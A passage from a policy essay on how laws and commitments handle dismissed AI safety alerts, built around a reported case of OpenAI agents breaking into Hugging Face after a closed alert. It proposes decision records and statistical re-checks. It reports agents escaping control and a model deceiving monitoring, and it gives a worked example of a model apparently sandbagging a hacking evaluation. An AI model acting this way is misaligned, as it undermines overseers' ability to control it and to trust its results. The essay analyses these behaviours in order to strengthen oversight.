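| Does it require an outside audit? | No | No | The code asks for outside evaluation in many cases | Yes |
| Does it protect staff who report problems? | Yes, with limits | No | The code asks companies not to retaliate | News accounts mention no protection |
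| Would it have captured the June alert? | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Not for an unreleased model | Only if auditors examine closed alerts |

### What counts as an incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not the developer has released them. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of incident:

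- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
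- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to produce it does not count.

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet this threshold. If the break-in did not meet it, an alert two weeks earlier would not have either.

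Lowering the threshold would solve only part of the problem, because the 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident. A reviewer who dismisses an alert has concluded that there is no incident, so a mistaken dismissal prevents the report. The developer has to explain its decision only when it concludes that an event qualifies as an incident.

New York's law handles this better because, under the New York State Legislature's amended text, the 72 hours begin either when a developer decides that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. A company with the relevant facts could not excuse its silence by saying that a reviewer had misread them. But the law defines an incident the same way California's does, so the June alert would still fall outside it. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes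 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's implementation of SB 53 to affect AI governance around the world.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. But the duty begins only once a company puts a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A developer could test an unreleased model for months and close every alert about it without having to file an incident report with the AI Office.

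### What stays in the company's files

SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. The June alert would have appeared in such a summary only if someone had already thought it important enough to include in a risk assessment.

The law also requires companies to keep information for five years, but only information they redact from the documents they must publish. A company could delete a closed alert that was never in one of those documents.

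A more promising route is the safety framework that both states require large developers to publish and follow. If OpenAI's framework promised a written reason for every serious alert that staff close, failing to write one would break the law. In New York the penalty could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. However, developers write their own frameworks, so they can limit their obligations by promising less.

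California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will cover incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. A low number of incidents in the report could mean that little went wrong or that developers classified most problems as something else.

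California is trying to obtain OpenAI's records through the courts. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state also says OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and cooperated with Bonta's office. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

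The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) cites a report that the agency is preparing to demand documents and testimony. The power to demand these is stronger than anything in SB 53's reporting rules, but a subpoena cannot produce the reason a warning was dismissed if nobody wrote that reason down.

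### Outside audits and the White House accord

An auditor could examine alerts that a developer never reported. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. New York also dropped outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

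The White House accord revives the idea as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four-point plan centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

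The companies will choose their auditors before they have settled the standards. Under standards that require only a process for reviewing alerts, OpenAI could have passed an audit in June, because its monitor raised an alert and its staff reviewed it. To detect the dismissal, an auditor would need to pick closed alerts and ask why staff had closed them.

Walker writes that the accord's rules resemble what the companies were already doing. That makes the rules easy to accept but unlikely to change the companies' behavior much unless the January standards go further. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding.

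### Protection for staff who disagree

SB 53 is most useful when an employee objects to the dismissal of a warning. According to FindLaw's copy of the text, a large developer must give certain staff an anonymous way to report dangers. It must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

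An employee who disputes the dismissal of a warning can therefore bring it to the board, even if every manager in between considers it trivial. General Motors shareholders lost their case because they could not show that the directors had known about the ignition switch. An AI company's directors would find it harder to claim they had not known about a problem that had appeared in a quarterly report.

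But the employee must believe in good faith that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring might have met this standard, but an engineer who only thought a port sweep deserved another look probably would not.

It is also unclear who qualifies for whistleblower protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects all employees who report violations of the law. When a report concerns a catastrophic risk that involves no violation, it protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An on-call security engineer may belong to this group, but a researcher who notices something odd in a colleague's test may not. Winshell's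 *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. New York left whistleblower protections out of its final law.

### OpenAI's firing of three researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had helped METR study the Hugging Face break-in. Two of the three had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in.

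According to Constantin, OpenAI says that the three broke its rules for handling sensitive information and that it was not punishing them for speaking up about safety. All three deny giving confidential material to outsiders. Both sides could be sincere if they disagree about what was confidential. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because texts that might have supported either account may no longer exist.

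SB 53 would not necessarily have protected these conversations. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to an outside research organisation, though other laws may apply. If the researchers had also raised concerns inside OpenAI, they could try to show that those concerns contributed to their dismissal. If they succeeded, OpenAI would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons.

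Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also wanted Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI can reasonably forbid staff to discuss its security weaknesses in private chats. But even if it was right about these three researchers, colleagues who don't know the details may conclude that keeping their doubts to themselves is safer. OpenAI could reduce that risk by specifying what staff may tell approved outsiders. Its November agreement with METR and three other organisations includes rules for talking to employees, which may specify some of this.

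### The proposal for a record before the decision

Neither state law requires a developer to record why it closed a warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers keep such a record for every consequential decision. It would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. The developer would have to start the record before acting. The proposal also covers decisions about "which incidents were classed as minor", so the record could include a dismissed alert.

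A supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get a summary saying who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. For the June alert, the summary might have read: "On 27 June the head of security let a test continue after an alert. One colleague objected. Agents in a later test broke into another company." (The role and the objection are invented.) The developer could withhold sensitive details if it stated why and for how long, but it could not hide that the record existed.

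The supervisor would be a team inside the company with the same access as employees. All participating developers would pay into a fund to cover its costs, so that no company paid its own supervisor. The team could halt certain actions, such as letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox. Outside evaluators can currently investigate and warn, but as far as Rosenbacke and colleagues can tell, nobody outside a developer can halt its actions. They also want the supervisor to record its own decisions not to act. This is sensible, because a supervisor who reads about an alert and does nothing has also dismissed the warning.

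Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers only to publish at first. Each company could publish its decision summaries without waiting for competitors. The power to stop work would come later, through a contract and eventually a law. The researchers also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than how many times someone stopped a project. Both numbers are easy to manipulate, since a company could stage minor objections and accept them, and the researchers expect companies to try.

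The main weakness is the word "consequential". The on-call staff evidently did not think the June alert was serious enough to stop the run, so they might not have thought it needed a record either. A developer could avoid this by listing the types of alert that always need one, such as any attempt to cross a security boundary. The paper also discloses a conflict of interest, since three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review.

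The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish traces showing what engineers asked AI agents to do and what the agents did. Those traces would have revealed the port sweep, but not why staff thought the run could continue. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". One useful amendment would require developers to keep the records of serious alerts they close and let the state inspect a selection.

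Research offers less guidance on what developers should record than one might expect. Ziosi and colleagues left recording and reporting out of their survey of open problems in managing AI risks, to keep the project manageable.

### What a useful record might look like

Suppose a developer is testing whether an unreleased model can hack. Its policy requires stronger safeguards if the model solves 80% of the tasks, and the model solves 31 out of 50 (62%). A monitor flags four of the 19 failures because the model found the security flaw and then stopped, which could mean that it failed on purpose. The team reviews the warning and closes it with this record:

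| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Warning | 3 March, 14:10. In four runs, the model found the flaw but did not use it. |
| Evidence | Read the four transcripts and the tool logs. Did not read the other 15 failures. |
| Preferred explanation | The attack tool crashed in three of the runs. The fourth has no clear cause. |
| Alternative explanations | Deliberate failure: possible, especially in the fourth run. Confusing instructions: unlikely, since the model solved 31 tasks with the same ones. |
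| Reason for closing | Even with all four solved, the score would be 35 out of 50 (70%), which is below 80%. |
| Dissent and reply | An evaluator wanted to rerun all 19 failures first, because a model that can solve 80% of such tasks would score 35 or less about 6% of the time. Reply: the rerun takes two days, and the team will finish it before giving the model internet access. |
| Owner | Head of cyber evaluations, who has authority to stop the tests. Name in the restricted copy. |
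| Expiry date | 17 March. The warning reopens unless the owner renews the closure. |
| Reopening triggers | Another sign of deliberate failure; a plan to give the model internet access; a rerun score above 70%; a change to the 80% threshold. |

The most useful part of the evidence field may be the note that nobody read the other 15 failures. The reason for closing relies on the assumption that the monitor caught every deliberate failure. If the model had also failed five of those 15 on purpose, its true score would be 40 out of 50, or exactly 80%. A later reviewer could quickly spot this, but would have nothing to check if the entry were only "false positive, below threshold".

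The dissenting evaluator was overruled but still changed the outcome, because the team promised to finish the rerun before giving the model internet access. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI has disclosed no comparable condition or reply to the staff who wanted to call the police. The owner in the example also has the authority to stop the tests, so the record identifies the person who controlled the decision.

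Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI agents stop running on a set expiry date unless someone renews their permission. If dismissals of warnings expired in the same way, the burden would fall on whoever wants a warning to stay closed. This would go further than the American and European rules on devices, drugs and banks, which let closed files stay closed indefinitely unless something new turns up. But renewal could become a habit, as it did with NASA's repeated launch waivers, so the owner should have to write down what the team has learned since the last renewal.

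A record like this might take 20 minutes. If 50 of the 951 monthly closures in the earlier example needed one, and the rest needed only a one-minute note, the work would take about 32 hours a month, well under half the 80 hours needed for five-minute notes on every closure. In an emergency, staff could pause the run first and complete the record before restarting it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule now calls for such a pause when staff cannot rule out a real problem.

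### How much random re-checking would find

A developer could also re-check a random sample of closed warnings, but this is a poor way to find rare mistakes. Suppose three of 1,000 dismissed warnings were real, and a second team rereads 100 of the 1,000. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the three is 1 − (900 × 899 × 898) ÷ (1,000 × 999 × 998), or about 27%.

| Dismissals reread | Chance of finding at least one of the three |
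|---|---|
| 100 | 27% |
| 300 | 66% |
| 500 | 88% |
| About 630 | 95% |

The second team would have to reread about 63% of the file to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three real warnings, and about 98% to have the same chance of finding all three. These figures assume that the team recognises every real warning it sees. If it recognises only 70% of them, it has about a 20% chance of finding at least one by rereading 100 dismissals.

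A sample with no mistakes is also easy to overinterpret. Even if the file contained 28 real warnings, a random sample of 100 alerts would include none of them about 5% of the time. A developer that announced "We checked 100 closed alerts and found no mistakes" would have shown that mistakes were not very common, but the file could still contain a handful of serious ones.

Choosing the right dismissals to reread helps much more than rereading a few extra ones. Suppose staff mark 100 of them because colleagues disagreed or a security boundary was involved. If there are three real warnings among all the dismissals, and each has an even chance of being in the marked group, rereading that group has an 87.5% chance of finding at least one. The dissent field in the record would make such cases easy to find.

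Random checks are still useful for finding common faults. If a reviewer closed 200 of the 1,000 alerts unread, a random sample of 100 would include about 20 of them. Random checks can also find dangers that nobody thought to put on the priority list. At Washington's airport, reviewers looked mainly for broken rules, so a second team that chose files the same way could have missed the same danger.

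### Objections to keeping these records

Developers have several reasons to resist, and none of them is frivolous.

| Objection | Reply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs will use the records in court | A good record can also show that a decision was reasonable when staff made it | A badly reasoned dismissal will still hurt the company |
| Paperwork will take time from safety work | Only serious warnings need a full record | Someone has to decide which warnings are serious |
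| The company will blame a junior employee | The owner must have real authority, and the record shows who else took part | Managers can still put pressure on the owner |
| The records will help attackers | The public sees only a summary | The full records become a target for thieves |
| Staff will stop writing things down | The software can refuse to close a warning without a reason | Staff can write something bland and have the real discussion by phone |

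The fear of lawsuits is probably the hardest to overcome, and companies may try to deal with it through legal privilege. In the United States, privilege generally lets a company keep its communications with lawyers confidential when their purpose is to get legal advice. A developer might therefore ask its lawyers to oversee every alert review, hoping to keep the analysis out of court, though privilege does not usually protect the underlying facts.

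Putting the record in a confidential legal memo could make staff more candid, but it would also discourage them from sharing what they found. In July, OpenAI's incident responders needed to know what their colleagues had learned in June, and such a memo would have been a poor way to tell them. It would make more sense to keep the working record open to everyone who handles alerts and have lawyers do a separate analysis if something goes badly wrong.

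A legislature could instead let regulators read the records but bar plaintiffs from using them. In aviation, federal law can similarly shield safety reports from disclosure. Barring plaintiffs would hurt victims such as the Tumbler Ridge families, whose case depends on OpenAI's internal messages. A reasonable compromise would protect the employee who reports a problem or objects to a decision, but not the decision or the reasons for it.

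Staff may stop writing things down. At General Motors, some employees took no notes at safety meetings, and mandatory fields would not have made them honest. Staff are more likely to write frankly if they have seen the company defend a colleague who made a careful decision that turned out badly, as a just culture requires.

### Whether to name the people who decide

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing a summary that names whoever is responsible for a decision and notes whether that person overrode a warning. Only the supervisor would receive the names of those who objected, so that junior staff could disagree without being penalized.

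There is a good case for recording names, because an investigator needs to know whom to interview, and job titles are a weak substitute in companies where people change roles or leave every few months. Names also make it harder for everyone involved to say that someone else made the decision. But public naming can lead to harassment and threats, especially after a mass shooting. It may also change what people decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that people with too much personal exposure will choose whatever is easiest to defend.

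Every record should probably include names, and the supervisor or regulator should see all of them. The public should see only the names of executives who make the final decision or override a written warning, because those executives have the power to decide otherwise and the pay and status that come with it. The published record can identify everyone else by role.

Under this rule, OpenAI would give only the roles of the staff who handled the June alert, but it would name the executives who reportedly turned down the request for better monitoring and whoever made the final decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge account. Naming the executives would also give junior staff some protection, since people have less reason to hunt for an engineer when they know which executive was in charge. The company should publish the executive's reasons and the objections along with the name, because readers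 without them will judge the executive only by the disaster.
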